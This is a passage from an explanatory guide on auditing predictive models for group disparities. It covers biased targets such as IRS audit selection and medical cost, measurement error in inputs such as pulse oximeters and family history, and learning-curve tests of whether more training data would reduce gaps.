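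To compare the two targets, Elzayn and colleagues needed outcomes for returns that the IRS would not normally have audited, so they used data from a research programme that audits randomly selected taxpayers. They trained one model to predict overclaimed credits and another to predict all underreported tax, then simulated audits of the 1.45% of claimants with the highest predictions from each model. They also simulated a perfect version of each model by replacing its predictions with the true amounts.

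| How the IRS selects claimants | Audit rate, Black claimants | Audit rate, other claimants |
|---|---|---|
| Actual practice | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Predicted credit overclaims | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| True credit overclaims | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Predicted total underreporting | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| True total underreporting | 0.74% | 1.63% |

Changing the target from overclaimed credits to total underreporting reversed the disparity. Black claimants more often listed a child who did not meet the legal rules, which produces large credit overclaims. The largest amounts of unpaid tax came from people who hid business income, and few of them were Black. The model for total underreporting also found more unpaid tax, an average of $10,164 per audited return compared with $5,952 for the model for overclaimed credits.

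The target explained only part of the disparity. Perfect detection of overclaimed credits would still leave a difference of 1.08 percentage points, compared with the actual 1.96. Elzayn and colleagues suggest that uneven prediction errors explain some of the rest. For example, birth certificates of children claimed by Black taxpayers more often lack the father's details, which is a problem with the inputs.

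The IRS's target is misspecified if the agency's aim is to recover unpaid tax. If the aim is to stop wrongful credit payments, the target is right, and the disagreement is about whether the agency should have that aim. Changing the target would lead to more audits of claimants with substantial business income, which cost about $370 each, compared with $23 for other claimants. In the simulations, the additional tax found far exceeded the additional cost, but the IRS would probably have to conduct fewer audits at first. The agency announced in 2023 that it would study whether it could handle more of the business cases by post, which would be cheaper.

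In medicine, the questionable label may be an expert's opinion. Radiologists rate the severity of arthritis in a knee X-ray on a standard scale, the Kellgren–Lawrence grade, and severity influences who is offered surgery. Black patients report more pain than other patients with the same grade. Some researchers suspected that the additional pain came from outside the knee, such as from stress. The other possibility was that the scale did not account for some painful damage.

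Stanford HAI describes a neural network that researchers from Stanford, Harvard, Chicago and Berkeley trained on X-rays alone to predict patients' reported pain levels instead of the radiologist's grade. In patients held back for testing, the network's predictions accounted for 43% of the racial difference in pain, compared with 9% for radiologists' grades. Networks trained without Black patients did worse than networks trained on the same number of patients of all races.

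The result suggests that the X-rays contain signs of painful damage that the standard grade leaves out. Causes outside the knee may also contribute, because more than half of the difference remained unexplained. A network may also pick up clues to a patient's race from an image and predict more pain for that reason alone. Checking whether its predictions correlate with pain among patients of the same race helps rule this out.

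### How to check the target

The investigator should begin by stating the intended target in words, without naming any column in the data. For the health programme, a first attempt might be "patients who are seriously ill". But health systems want to find the patients who will benefit most from extra care, and they assume that these are the sickest. So even a perfect measure of illness would be a stand-in for benefit. This step assumes that the people who use the model agree on its purpose. When they don't, as with tax audits, statistical tests cannot resolve the disagreement.

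Next, the investigator lists every step that turns a case into a label and asks whether the groups differ at each one. For medical cost, a patient has to notice a symptom, find time for an appointment, travel to it, and trust the doctor enough to accept treatment. The doctor has to take the complaint seriously and order care, and the insurer has to record the bill. Obermeyer and colleagues cite evidence of racial differences at several of these steps, even among insured patients. Making an accurate list requires detailed knowledge of the process, so the investigator needs help from nurses, billing staff and patients. The list also shows which second outcomes would be useful for comparison. A blood test result avoids many of the steps that produce a bill, while the number of hospital visits depends on most of them.

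The main statistical test, which Obermeyer and colleagues used, compares the groups at each score, first on the recorded target and then on a second outcome closer to the intended one. In the clinic example, patients with a score of 9 all cost 9, but their average need is 9 in group A and 12 in group B. The first comparison is necessary because a difference in the second outcome alone could have another cause, such as a missing feature that makes the model underestimate both cost and need in group B. If the groups match on the recorded target but differ on the second outcome, the two outcomes must be related differently in the two groups.

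This test assumes that the second outcome is equally accurate in both groups, and that whether it is missing for a person does not depend on the combination of group and illness. It also assumes that decisions based on the score have not changed the outcome. If patients with high scores get extra care and it works, they will look healthier afterwards, and the comparison will be misleading. Obermeyer and colleagues ran several checks that ruled out a large effect of this kind.

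Another approach is to have experts relabel a random sample from each group. The sample should include cases with negative labels, because missed diagnoses are among those. The experts should not know the original label or, where possible, the patient's group. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, provide a useful account of what this can achieve. They describe a label as the truth plus three kinds of error:

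label = truth + difficulty of the case + tendency of the labeller + momentary error

Experts sometimes make momentary errors because they are tired or distracted, and an investigator can find out how common these are by asking each expert to label some cases twice. Using several experts helps to average out individual tendencies. Neither step removes an error that all the experts share. Ten more radiologists using the same scale would have given the knee X-rays much the same grades, and the investigator might have taken their agreement as proof of accuracy. Chew and colleagues add that people may legitimately disagree on some tasks, such as labelling hate speech, so there may be no single correct label.

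Relabelling is more convincing when the new label comes from a better source than opinion. Petersen and colleagues point to a study of skin disease in which fine-tuning models on biopsy-confirmed diagnoses greatly reduced the differences in performance between skin colours. But biopsy results exist only for patients whose doctors ordered a biopsy, so this solution can bring back the problem of selectively observed outcomes. The random tax audits avoid that problem because the IRS selected returns regardless of whether they looked suspicious. A lender could do something similar by approving a small random sample of applicants it would usually reject, and accepting the losses.

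When no single measure is good enough, the investigator can combine several in a measurement model. Such a model treats the intended target as a hidden quantity that influences all the measures, which are called indicators. In a simple version, each indicator is

indicator = weight × true need + shift for group B + random error

The shift is how much too high or too low the indicator is for members of B, compared with other people who have the same true need. Psychologists call this differential item functioning, and test for it to find exam questions that are harder for one group than for another group of equal ability.

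In *Fair inference on error-prone outcomes*, Boeschoten, van Kesteren and colleagues (2020) applied a model of this kind to the synthetic version of the hospital's records released with the health cost study. They used eight indicators, including cost, chronic conditions, blood pressure and blood sugar. At the same estimated health, costs were 21.9% higher for white patients (95% confidence interval 18.7% to 25.2%). Adjusting a cost-based score for race only slightly reduced the difference in illness between Black and white patients with the same score. Predicting the hidden health variable instead nearly eliminated that difference. Some of this improvement was to be expected, because the researchers judged the new score by health measures similar to those they had used to construct it.

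The model assumes that the indicators are related to each other only through true need. Cost and avoidable cost probably break this assumption, since distance from a hospital affects both. If most of the indicators depend on access to care, the hidden variable will partly measure access, and the model will score people with poor access as healthier than they are. An investigator should therefore choose indicators from different sources, such as a blood test, a patient questionnaire and a doctor's diagnosis, and check whether the results change when one is left out. Boeschoten and colleagues also assume linear relations and normally distributed errors.

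### When the second outcome may be biased too

The second outcome is also a label, and it can have measurement problems of its own. Doctors diagnose chronic conditions, so people who visit doctors less get fewer diagnoses. Boeschoten and colleagues found a large shift between groups in the number of chronic conditions as well as in cost, so the measure that exposed the problem with cost is also open to question.

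The clinic example shows what the equal-score test can and can't establish. Suppose cost and the second outcome are both equal to need in group A, so patients in A with a score of 9 have a second outcome of 9. Several situations are possible in group B.

| Situation in group B | Cost per unit of need | Second outcome per unit of need | Second outcome at a score of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only cost is biased | 0.75 | 1.00 | 12 |
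| Only the second outcome is biased | 1.00 | 1.33 | 12 |
| Both understate need equally | 0.75 | 0.75 | 9 |
| The second outcome understates need less than cost does | 0.75 | 0.90 | 10.8 |

The first two situations produce identical data. In one, B's patients are sicker than their costs suggest, and in the other, the second outcome overstates their illness. In the third situation, cost is badly biased, but the test shows no difference because the second outcome has the same bias. The test measures only the ratio of the two biases, and a larger sample would only make that measurement more precise.

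Adding indicators does not remove the problem. If everyone in B were sicker by a fixed amount, and every indicator understated their need by a matching amount, the records would look the same as if B were healthier and every indicator were accurate. A measurement model can estimate the difference in need between groups only by assuming that at least one indicator's error does not differ by group, or that the differences in error balance out in a specified way. The data can show that the indicators disagree about B, but not which is right.

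Petersen and colleagues describe label bias as fundamentally unobservable in purely observational data. Kusner and Loftus explain in *The Long Road to Fairer Algorithms* (2020) that many causal models can fit the same dataset, so choosing between them requires experiments, expert knowledge or explicit assumptions. Experiments can test individual steps in how a label is produced. For example, researchers can show doctors two patient profiles that differ only in a name associated with an ethnic group, and compare the treatments they recommend. Obermeyer and colleagues cite a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to Black or white doctors. The patients accepted more preventive care from Black doctors, which is direct evidence that the amount of care in the records depends on more than need.

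Knowing the likely direction of a bias can also be enough. In the hospital data, Black patients had more chronic conditions than white patients but fewer outpatient visits, 4.31 a year against 4.94. Doctors had fewer chances to diagnose them, so the records probably understate their illness. If so, the hospital data resemble the last row of the table, and the true difference in health at a given score was larger than 26%.

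An investigator can also ask how biased the second outcome would have to be to account for the result. If the cost target were not the problem, the hospital's records would have to overstate Black patients' chronic conditions by about 26% relative to white patients'. The blood tests and blood pressure readings, which depend much less on a doctor's judgement, would have to be wrong in the same direction. That is possible, but much less plausible than the explanation that people with worse access to care have lower medical bills.

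## Checking whether the inputs are measured equally well in every group

If the target is sound, the investigator can check the features next. Input measurement error is the difference between a feature's recorded value and its true value. A cuff may show a blood pressure of 128 when the true figure is 120, or a patient's file may list no family history of cancer because nobody asked. Random error may be equally large in every group or larger in one. Recorded values may also be systematically too high or too low in one group (an offset). These errors affect a model differently, and some tests detect one kind but miss another.

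### Equal random error in every group

One might expect noise of the same size in everyone's data to harm everyone equally. Khani and Liang proved that it doesn't if the groups differ in their true values. The simplest case has one feature with true value z, and an outcome equal to z. The records contain x = z + u, where the noise u averages zero and is unrelated to z. With unlimited data, training on squared error fits a line with

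slope = covariance of x and the outcome / variance of x = V / (V + N)

where V is the variance of the true values across everyone and N is the variance of the noise. Noise increases the variance of x but not its covariance with the outcome, so the slope is below its true value of 1 however many records there are. Statisticians call this attenuation bias. The fitted line passes through the overall mean, which gives

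prediction = overall mean + slope × (x − overall mean)

Noise averages out within a group, so a group's average prediction is the overall mean plus the slope times the difference between the group's mean and the overall mean. If the slope is below 1, each group's average prediction is closer to the overall mean than the group's actual mean is.

Suppose a university wants to predict a student's real knowledge, z, from a test score, x. Groups A and B are equal in size, with true averages of 50 and 60. Within each group, the variance of knowledge is 100 and the noise variance of the test score is 31.25. Across both groups, the variance of knowledge is 125, because each group's average is 5 points from the overall mean of 55, which adds 5² = 25. The slope for predicting z from x is 125/(125 + 31.25) = 0.8. The average prediction is therefore 55 − 0.8 × 5 = 51 for A and 55 + 0.8 × 5 = 59 for B.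 On average, the model overestimates A by 1 point and underestimates B by 1 point, so some students in B will lose places to less knowledgeable students in A.

The average squared error is 25 in both groups, so an audit that measured only squared error would find no difference between them. It would find one if the groups differed in size. If 80% of the students belong to A, the overall mean moves to 52, and the model overestimates A by 0.4 points and underestimates B by 1.7, which makes B's squared error 2.7 higher. Squared error also differs if true values are more spread out in one group, because a line that is too flat fits people far from the average badly.

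Adding group membership as a feature removes the average error because the model can now give each group its own intercept. The slope then depends only on the variation within groups, so it becomes 100/131.25 = 0.76. With groups of equal size, the squared error falls from 25 to 23.8. But a student whose true value is 65 now gets an average prediction of 61.4 in A and 63.8 in B, a difference of 2.4 points caused by group membership.

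This adjustment can also outlast the difference that justified it. If B's true average fell to 50, the model without group membership would immediately give both groups the same average prediction, while the model with it would still add 2.4 points for everyone in B. Khani and Liang calculated that retraining shrinks this unwarranted difference roughly in proportion to 1/(K + 1) when the training data contain one old batch and K new ones in which the groups have equal averages.

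They tested the theory by fitting linear regressions to three datasets: crime rates in 1,994 US communities, the final grades of 20,798 law students, and the final grades of 649 secondary school students. They added random noise of equal variance to every feature except group membership, increased the noise step by step, and averaged the results over 100 random splits of the data.

| Dataset and groups | Gap in squared error, without group membership | Gap in squared error, with group membership | Gap in average error, without group membership |
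|---|---|---|---|
| Communities, by race | Grew | Grew | Grew |
| Law students, by race | Grew | No increase | Grew |
| Law students, by sex | No increase | No increase | No increase |
| School students, by sex | No increase | No increase | Grew |

The results match the formulas. White students made up 86% of the law students, so a shared line fitted them better than it fitted the others, and giving the model group membership removed the others' disadvantage. Male and female law students had nearly identical average grades, and noise affected them alike. With group membership, the average error was zero in every group, but where the groups' averages differed, the model put more weight on membership as the noise increased. The relations in these datasets are not exactly linear and the original features were already imperfect, so the theory seems to hold even when its assumptions are not met.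 The experiment shows that noise can widen a gap, but not how much of the gap in the original data came from noise.

### Larger random error in one group

Suppose two groups, A and B, have the same average on a blood test and the same true variance of 100, but A's clinic uses a good instrument (noise variance 25) and B's uses a poor one (noise variance 100). The best slope for predicting the true value from the reading is 100/125 = 0.8 for A and 100/200 = 0.5 for B. If the groups are the same size, a single line fitted to both has a slope of about 0.62, which gives too little weight to A's readings and too much to B's.

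| Model | Slope for A | Slope for B | Squared error, A | Squared error, B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One line for both groups | 0.62 | 0.62 | 24.3 | 52.7 | 28.4 |
| A separate slope for each group | 0.80 | 0.50 | 20.0 | 50.0 | 30.0 |

Separate slopes improve the predictions for both groups but widen the gap, so someone who tracked only the gap would reject an improvement. Adding group membership as a simple extra feature would change nothing here, because it only shifts a group's predictions up or down and the averages already match. The model needs an interaction term that lets the weight of the reading differ by group. This makes the best use of B's poor readings, but closing the gap would require a better instrument at B's clinic.

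*Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* (Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson, 2024) examines an example from cancer screening. A family history of colorectal cancer is a standard risk factor, but earlier research had found that doctors document it less well for Black patients. The data covered 53,805 Black and 24,031 white adults, recruited mainly through community health centres in the southeastern United States. Black participants were more likely than white participants to say they did not know their family history (7.2% against 4.4%) and less likely to report an affected relative (5.9% against 8.4%). Yet they were slightly more likely to develop the cancer within ten years (1.5% against 1.3%).

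Among white participants, a reported family history multiplied the odds of cancer by 1.74. Among Black participants the figure was 0.98 (95% confidence interval 0.72 to 1.29), so their answers were almost no help in predicting cancer. A model without race used a single odds ratio of 1.26 for family history, and it underestimated risk for Black participants and overestimated it for white participants. A second model, which included race and its interaction with family history, was better calibrated for both groups, although the AUROC for Black participants rose only from 0.608 to 0.611. The choice of model had a larger effect on who would count as high-risk. Black participants made up 66.1% of the half with the highest predicted risk under the first model and 74.4% under the second.

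These results bear on a dispute about whether medical algorithms should use race. Vyas, Eisenstein and Jones (2020), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, warn that algorithms that adjust for race may direct more attention or resources to white patients than to minorities. Zink and colleagues agree that some adjustments rest on dubious data or racist beliefs, and that doctors have mistaken the effects of social conditions for biological differences. But they object to removing race without checking the effect. In their data, removing it would reduce the number of Black patients recommended for screening. They also accept that an adjustment can do harm if the model overfits or its target is biased, and that better records would be better than correcting for bad ones.

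The case for using race in this model seems good, but under-reporting of family history probably explains only a little of it. Suppose that one in ten Black participants with no recorded family history really had one, and that it raised their risk as much as it did for white participants. The odds ratio for recorded family history would fall only from 1.74 to about 1.62, far from the observed 0.98. It would fall close to 1 only if many of the reported histories were also wrong, or if family history mattered less in this group for some other reason. Chance may also have contributed.

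In the second model, Black participants without a reported family history had 38% higher odds of cancer than comparable white participants. Unrecorded histories on the scale just described would account for about 7%. Zink and colleagues attribute the difference to several factors, including access to care and screening. They found similar results when they added education, income and insurance to the model and when they coded family history in other ways. The race term appears to reflect mostly factors other than poor family history records, and a hospital that fixed those records would probably still find a difference.

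### An offset in one group

A pulse oximeter is a clip, usually worn on a finger, that estimates blood oxygen by shining light through the skin. Melanin absorbs some of the light, and the device tends to overestimate oxygen in people with darker skin. In an example from Stanford Health Policy's *How a Biased Medical Device Is Widening the Racial Health Gap*, a Black patient with a reading of 94% may have a true level of 91% or lower. *Racial Bias in Pulse Oximetry Measurement* (Sjoding, Dickson and colleagues, 2020) started the current debate, but laboratory research on the problem is older. *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025), a draft guidance from the FDA, which regulates medical devices in the US, cites work from 2005 and notes that the differences in accuracy are clearest when blood oxygen is low.

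*Cause, effect, and remediation of melanin-associated bias in pulse oximetry* (2026) calculates that Black patients are 2.1 times as likely as white patients to have dangerously low oxygen that a pulse oximeter misses. By the same calculation, a single-wavelength light source would reduce that risk by 83% for Black patients and 65% for white patients. A correction by race could not help white patients in this way.

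Some diagnostic scores use the oximeter's reading as an input. Doctors grade sleep apnoea, in which breathing repeatedly stops or weakens during sleep, partly by counting the events that lower blood oxygen. According to *Sex, but Not Race, Influences OSA Diagnosis* (2025), the US public insurer Medicare and many private insurers count a partial blockage only if oxygen falls by at least 4%. Researchers at Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group, tested this rule in two large cohorts and published the results in the *American Journal of Respiratory and Critical Care Medicine*. Healthcare in Europe's *Pulse oximetry may miss sleep apnea in Black patients* (2026) reports that, among breathing events defined by airflow, the share that met the 4% criterion was 21% lower in Black than in white participants in one cohort and 20% lower in the other.

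The device's error must grow as oxygen falls to produce this result, because a constant error would cancel out when the device calculates the fall. Suppose a patient's oxygen falls from 95% to 90%, and the device reads 1 point too high at the start and 2.5 points too high at the end. It shows a fall from 96% to 92.5%, which is 3.5 points instead of 5, so the event goes uncounted. This fits the laboratory evidence that the bias is worse at low oxygen.

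The researchers did not compare the oximeter with blood samples, so Black participants' oxygen may really have fallen less during each event. That explanation is less plausible because a severity measure based on heart rate showed no comparable racial difference. This measure was also associated with later heart disease or death among Black participants in both cohorts, while the oxygen-based measures were not significantly associated with either. *Sex, but Not Race, Influences OSA Diagnosis* compared the 4% rule with a 3% rule that also uses the oximeter. That comparison might not reveal an error that affects both rules, so the paper does not necessarily contradict these results.

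The 4% rule is fixed, but a trained model can partly compensate for a constant measurement error. Suppose a patient's risk score should rise by 5 points for each point their oxygen level drops. True oxygen levels have the same average and a variance of 9 in groups A and B, but the device reads 3 points too high for everyone in B.

- A developer who trains the model only on A will underestimate B's score by 3 × 5 = 15 points.
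- With equal numbers from both groups, the fitted slope is 4 points per point of oxygen. The model overestimates A by 6 points and underestimates B by 6.
- If B makes up 5% of the training data, the model underestimates B by 13.6 points and overestimates A by only 0.7.
- With group membership as a feature, the average error disappears in both groups.

The last result depends on accurate labels. If a model uses oxygen readings to predict diagnoses that doctors made under the 4% rule, the same faulty device has affected both the feature and the label. The model may then look equally accurate in both groups and still miss disease in Black patients. Group membership corrects only for the group's average offset, and skin tone varies widely among people of the same race. Ali Azarbarzin, the sleep study's first author, rejects separate diagnostic thresholds by race and argues for more accurate measurements.

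Offsets can come from the choice of measure as well as from devices. *ProbLog4Fairness* (Adriaensen, Van Praet and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a lender that measures job stability by the number of days an applicant worked in the past three years. This measure understates job stability for women who took maternity leave.

### Comparing readings with a reference instrument

The most direct test is to measure the same people at the same moment with both the deployed instrument and a more accurate reference instrument. Within each group, the average difference between the two readings is the offset, and the variance of the differences shows the size of the random error, including any noise in the reference. Plotting the differences against the reference values shows whether the error changes with the true level, as it seems to with oximeters.

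The FDA draft describes such a test. A manufacturer recruits at least 150 healthy volunteers and lowers their blood oxygen in a laboratory while staff collect at least 3,000 pairs of oximeter readings and arterial blood samples. The pairs have to cover true oxygen levels from 70% to 100%. Staff assess skin tone by eye on a ten-level scale and also measure it with an instrument. At least a quarter of the volunteers should come from each of three bands of the scale. The manufacturer has to show statistically that the average error differs between bands by no more than 3.5 points at true oxygen levels up to 85%, and by no more than 1.5 points above that.

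These recommendations are not legally binding and are not yet final. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that in October 2026, finishing the oximeter guidance was one of the agency's second-tier priorities for the coming fiscal year.

A device can pass this test and still cause errors in a model's predictions. The limits allow a 1.4-point offset at high oxygen levels. In the example above, that offset would lower a patient's risk score by 7 points if the developer had trained the model only on people with accurate readings. A device could also read 1.4 points too high just above 85% and 3.4 points too high just below it, which would understate a fall in oxygen by 2 points. The test uses healthy volunteers, whereas hospital patients often have poor circulation, which also affects the readings. An investigator could instead use paired readings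 from hospital records, but doctors order arterial blood tests mainly for patients they are already worried about, and the two readings may be minutes apart.

Many features have no reference instrument. To check a family history, an investigator would need the relatives' medical records, and those may be missing more often for the same group.

### Repeating the measurement

When no reference exists, the investigator can measure the same people twice with the same instrument. If the two errors are independent, the variance of the difference between the readings is twice the noise variance. In the student example, the difference between a person's two test scores would have a variance of 62.5, so the noise variance is 31.25. Comparing this estimate across groups shows whether one group's readings are noisier. Khani and Liang recommend using repeated measurements to estimate the noise and correct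 the model for it, since neither more data nor a separate classifier for each group solves the problem.

Repeating a measurement can't detect an offset. An oximeter that reads 3 points too high will do so both times, and the error cancels in the difference. Repetition also misses any random error that stays the same each time a person is measured. Someone who has never heard about an aunt's cancer will answer "no" at every interview, so answers to a family history question can be consistent but wrong for thousands of people. The estimate of measurement error is therefore best read as a minimum, provided that the true value did not change between the two measurements.

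### Comparing slopes within each group

Zink and colleagues tested for unequal measurement without taking new measurements. They fitted a separate model for each group and compared how strongly the feature predicted the outcome. Random error in a feature flattens its slope, so a flatter slope in one group suggests noisier data there. An investigator can also fit one model with an interaction between group and feature, which gives a confidence interval for the difference. For family history, the odds ratio among Black participants was 0.56 times that among white participants (95% confidence interval 0.37 to 0.87).

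Several other things can flatten a slope. The formula V / (V + N) contains the variance of the true values, so a group whose members are more alike will have a flatter slope even if the instrument is equally accurate for everyone. In the student example, the slope within a group is 0.76, but it would be 0.62 with the same noise if the variance of knowledge were 50 instead of 100. The feature may also matter less in one group, or the outcome may be less well recorded there. If two groups have the same noise and the same variance, their slopes will be equally flat, and the test will find no difference between them even though the model may still overestimate one group and underestimate the other.

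A constant offset shifts the whole line up or down without changing its slope. A missing feature that raises risk in one group produces a shift that looks the same, so the investigator needs paired readings to tell the two causes apart.

### Adding noise on purpose

The experiment that Khani and Liang ran on three datasets can also be used to test a deployed model. The investigator adds random noise of known size to a feature, retrains the model and measures how the gap in errors between groups changes. If doubling the likely noise hardly changes the gap, random error in that feature is probably not an important cause.

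If the gap grows, the investigator can estimate what it would be without noise. In the student example with equal groups, the gap in average error between A and B is 2 points. Adding noise with a variance of 31.25 raises it to 3.3, and adding 62.5 raises it to 4.3. A curve through these three values, extended back by 31.25 to zero noise, gives a gap of about 0.3, close to the correct answer of zero. A straight line through the first two values would give 0.7. To know how far back to extend the curve, the investigator needs an estimate of the existing noise from repeated or paired readings.

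The simulation includes only the errors that the investigator adds. Adding noise that averages zero can't reveal an offset, and adding equal noise to every group can't reveal that one group's data were already noisier. The investigator can simulate those errors by shifting one group's values or adding noise to that group alone, but the result shows only how much damage such an error would do, not whether the data contain it.

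Adriaensen and colleagues specified how often a recorded feature was wrong in each group, and during training the model weighed the possible true values accordingly. On synthetic data with known error rates, its accuracy came close to that of a model trained on error-free data. They did not test the method for measurement error on real data. The error rates have to come from knowledge of the measurement process or from a small sample with both true and recorded values. They ruled out estimating the rates together with the classifier because different combinations of the two can fit the biased data equally well. For a hospital, a few hundred patients with careful paired readings could therefore be more useful than a much larger set of ordinary records.

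## Testing whether more training data would help

If the target and the inputs pass these checks, the model may have had too few examples from the group. Collecting more data is a common remedy but is often expensive. The investigator can predict much of the benefit beforehand by training the model on increasingly large subsets of the existing data and measuring how quickly each group's error falls.

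### When a shortage of examples hurts a group

A small group gets less accurate predictions when the best way to predict its outcomes differs from the best way to predict everyone else's. Suppose a hospital predicts how many days patients need to recover from an operation. Patients in group B take 3 days longer on average than patients in group A with the same features, and recovery times have a variance of 100 around the best prediction. The hospital has data on thousands of patients from A and only a few from B.

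A rigid model that treats both groups alike will predict about 3 days too few for B, which adds 3² = 9 to B's squared error. Adding more patients from A won't change that. A flexible model can adjust separately for B, but it must estimate the adjustment from B's patients alone. With n patients from B, the uncertainty in that estimate adds 100/n to B's squared error, which is 20 with 5 patients, 4 with 25 and 1 with 100. With fewer than about 11 patients from B, the flexible model has a larger squared error for B than the rigid one.

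*Representation Matters* (Rolf, Worledge and colleagues, 2021) derives this pattern for linear regression. Data from every group help to estimate the effects of the shared features, but only a group's own data help to estimate its adjustment.

A shortage of training data from one group does little harm if the best prediction rule is the same for both groups. Examples from another group can even be more useful than a group's own. Petersen and colleagues describe their earlier study of Alzheimer's disease in brain scans, in which replacing some of the men in the training data with women slightly improved predictions for both sexes. They suggest that this can happen when the best rule is similar in both groups but one group's data are less noisy.

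It is hard to guess which groups will benefit from more training data of their own. Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, trained models on chest X-rays, photographs of skin lesions and online comments. They then trained the models further on datasets of constant size in which one group's share ranged from 0% to 100%. The X-ray model was equally accurate for older patients whether or not the further training included any. The skin model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source when the further training included none of them. Neither a group's share of the original data nor the model's initial accuracy for that group consistently predicted whether the group would benefit.

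Alloula and colleagues offer an explanation based on a neural network's representation of each image, which is the list of numbers the network computes from the image and then classifies. If patients from two groups with the same diagnosis have similar representations, a rule that works for one group should work for the other. They measure similarity with the total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. They prove that if this distance is at most ε for each diagnosis, changing the groups' shares of the training data can change a group's accuracy by at most 2ε plus the change in overall accuracy. The proof assumes that the representations stay fixed.

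This limit is loose. In a test with red and green handwritten digits, the distance between the colours was about 0.085, which would allow accuracy to change by up to 17 points, but it hardly changed. The correlation found in real data is more useful. Groups defined by the type of image, such as the angle of an X-ray, had the most distinct representations and depended most on their own data. In two large radiology models, balancing the data by imaging procedure or angle raised average group accuracy by about 3 points, while balancing by sex or race had little effect.

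An investigator could therefore measure these distances before deciding what to collect. But the experiments kept the total number of examples constant. When changing a group's share made no difference, its examples were no more useful than other people's, though a larger dataset might still have helped everyone.

### Running the learning-curve test

A learning curve plots a model's error against the number of training examples. Chen and colleagues fitted one for each group, and their procedure works for most deployed models:

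1. Set aside test data with enough people from each group, and use the same test data throughout.
2. Draw random training sets of several sizes from the remaining data, such as an eighth, a quarter, a half and all of it.
3. Train a new model on each training set, tuning its settings again each time, and repeat with fresh random draws. Chen and colleagues averaged over 50 repetitions.
4. For each group, fit the curve error = a × n^(−b) + d to the average errors, where n is the number of training examples from the group.
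5. Extend the curve to a sample size that the developer could afford. Resample the results and refit the curve many times to get an interval for the prediction.

In this formula, a sets the size of the error that more data can remove, b sets how fast that error shrinks, and d is the error that remains with unlimited data. This remaining error consists of irreducible error and any statistical bias that persists in large samples.

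The next table shows two invented groups with the same error today.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted curve | 0.14 + n^(−0.5) | 0.10 + n^(−0.5) |
| Training examples now | 10,000 | 400 |
| Error now | 0.14 + 0.01 = 0.15 | 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.15 |
| Error with four times the data | 0.14 + 0.005 = 0.145 | 0.10 + 0.025 = 0.125 |

An audit would find no gap in error between these groups, but adding 1,200 examples from B would reduce B's error five times as much as adding 30,000 from A would reduce A's. Quadrupling the whole dataset would create a gap of 0.02. Chen and colleagues show that two curves of this kind can cross twice, so a gap may close and then reopen as the data grow. Extrapolating each group's curve separately is safer than extrapolating the gap.

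The floor is much harder to estimate than the benefit of a moderate increase in data. On B's curve, the errors at 100, 200 and 400 examples are 0.200, 0.171 and 0.150. A curve with no floor, 0.52 × n^(−0.2075), gives 0.200, 0.173 and 0.150. The largest difference is 0.002, which random variation between training runs could easily hide. At 1,600 examples, the two curves predict errors of 0.125 and 0.113, so either would justify collecting more data. But with unlimited data, they predict errors of 0.10 and zero.

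The formula also applies only if error falls steadily as training examples are added. A neural network's error can rise temporarily when the number of examples roughly matches the size of the network. Plotting the points before fitting a curve should show any large rise of this kind.

### A group's own data and everyone else's

Drawing smaller samples from the whole dataset reduces A and B together. If B's error rises, the investigator can't tell which loss caused it. Rolf and colleagues therefore model a group's error with separate terms for its own examples and for the total:

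error of a group = s × (examples from the group)^(−p) + t × (all examples)^(−q) + d

If s is zero, the group's own examples have no special value. If t is zero, examples from other groups don't help the group. To estimate both, the investigator has to vary the number of examples from each group separately, for instance by keeping all of A's data while removing some of B's.

Rolf and colleagues fitted this formula to five datasets. In a collection of skin lesions, predictions for patients aged 55 or over depended almost entirely on data from that age group, whereas younger patients also benefited from the older patients' data. In a set of book reviews, both terms mattered for both genres. But in many cases, very different parameter values fitted the data about equally well. Alloula and colleagues also tried curves of this kind and found them so unstable that they used straight lines instead.

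The formula has a surprising implication for developers who care only about average accuracy. If p is the same for every group, the lowest overall error comes from collecting each group in proportion to

(share of the population × s)^(1/(p + 1))

Suppose B is 10% of the population, s is equal in both groups and p is 0.5. The formula gives 0.215 for B and 0.932 for A, so B should make up 0.215/(0.215 + 0.932) = 19% of the training data, almost twice its share of the population. An additional example reduces error more in a group with few examples, and up to a point this outweighs the group's small contribution to the average error. The exact figure isn't reliable because the fitted values of p differed between groups, but the calculation is a reason to doubt that a small sample from a minority is efficient.

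To test whether a small sample can guide a larger collection, Rolf and colleagues fitted the formula to 2,500 history reviews and 2,500 fantasy reviews. They then used it to choose the mix of genres for a new training set, to minimize the higher of the two groups' errors. On average, the chosen mix did better than equal numbers or population shares, without increasing the overall error. But across ten random pilot samples, the recommended share of one genre ranged from almost zero to 4% for a new training set of 5,000 reviews, and from almost zero to 82% for one of 40,000. A pilot of this size may support a decision about the next few thousand examples, but not one about a collection many times larger.

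### Income, intensive care and book reviews

Chen and colleagues' 2018 learning curves used random forests (averages of many decision trees) and simple regression models. When they predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000, increasing the training set from 1,000 to 10,000 people reduced the gap in false negative rates between men and women by 40%. They estimated that about 4 points of the gap would remain with unlimited data. The gap in false positive rates was about 8 points with the full training set, and they estimated that it would still be about 8 with unlimited data, so more data would mainly reduce the gap in false negative rates.

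The second task was to predict deaths in hospital from the notes of 25,879 intensive care patients. More training data reduced the error for all five ethnic groups and narrowed some of the gaps between them. Group size did not reliably predict accuracy. The model was most accurate for Hispanic patients, who made up about 3% of the data, while White patients made up about 71%. Among cancer patients, more data did not necessarily reduce error for every group, and Chen and colleagues recommend collecting more features for those patients instead.

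The book reviews gave the most encouraging result. Only 18% of the 13,244 reviews were of books by women, and the squared error in predicting a review's rating was 0.358 for those reviews and 0.224 for reviews of books by men. The researchers then kept the number of reviews of men's books at 1,939 and increased the number of reviews of women's books from a tenth of that number until the two were equal. The error for women's books fell far below the error for men's. The researchers suggest that collecting more reviews of women's books might eliminate the gap.

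That experiment is good evidence that a shortage contributed to the gap, but the curves fitted to the same data are less convincing. They put the floor at about 0.001 for both groups, which would mean that a model with enough reviews could predict ratings almost perfectly from the text. This is hard to believe, because people who write similar reviews often give different ratings. A much higher floor would probably have fit the data about as well. The matching floors are therefore weak evidence that ratings were equally hard to predict for both groups.

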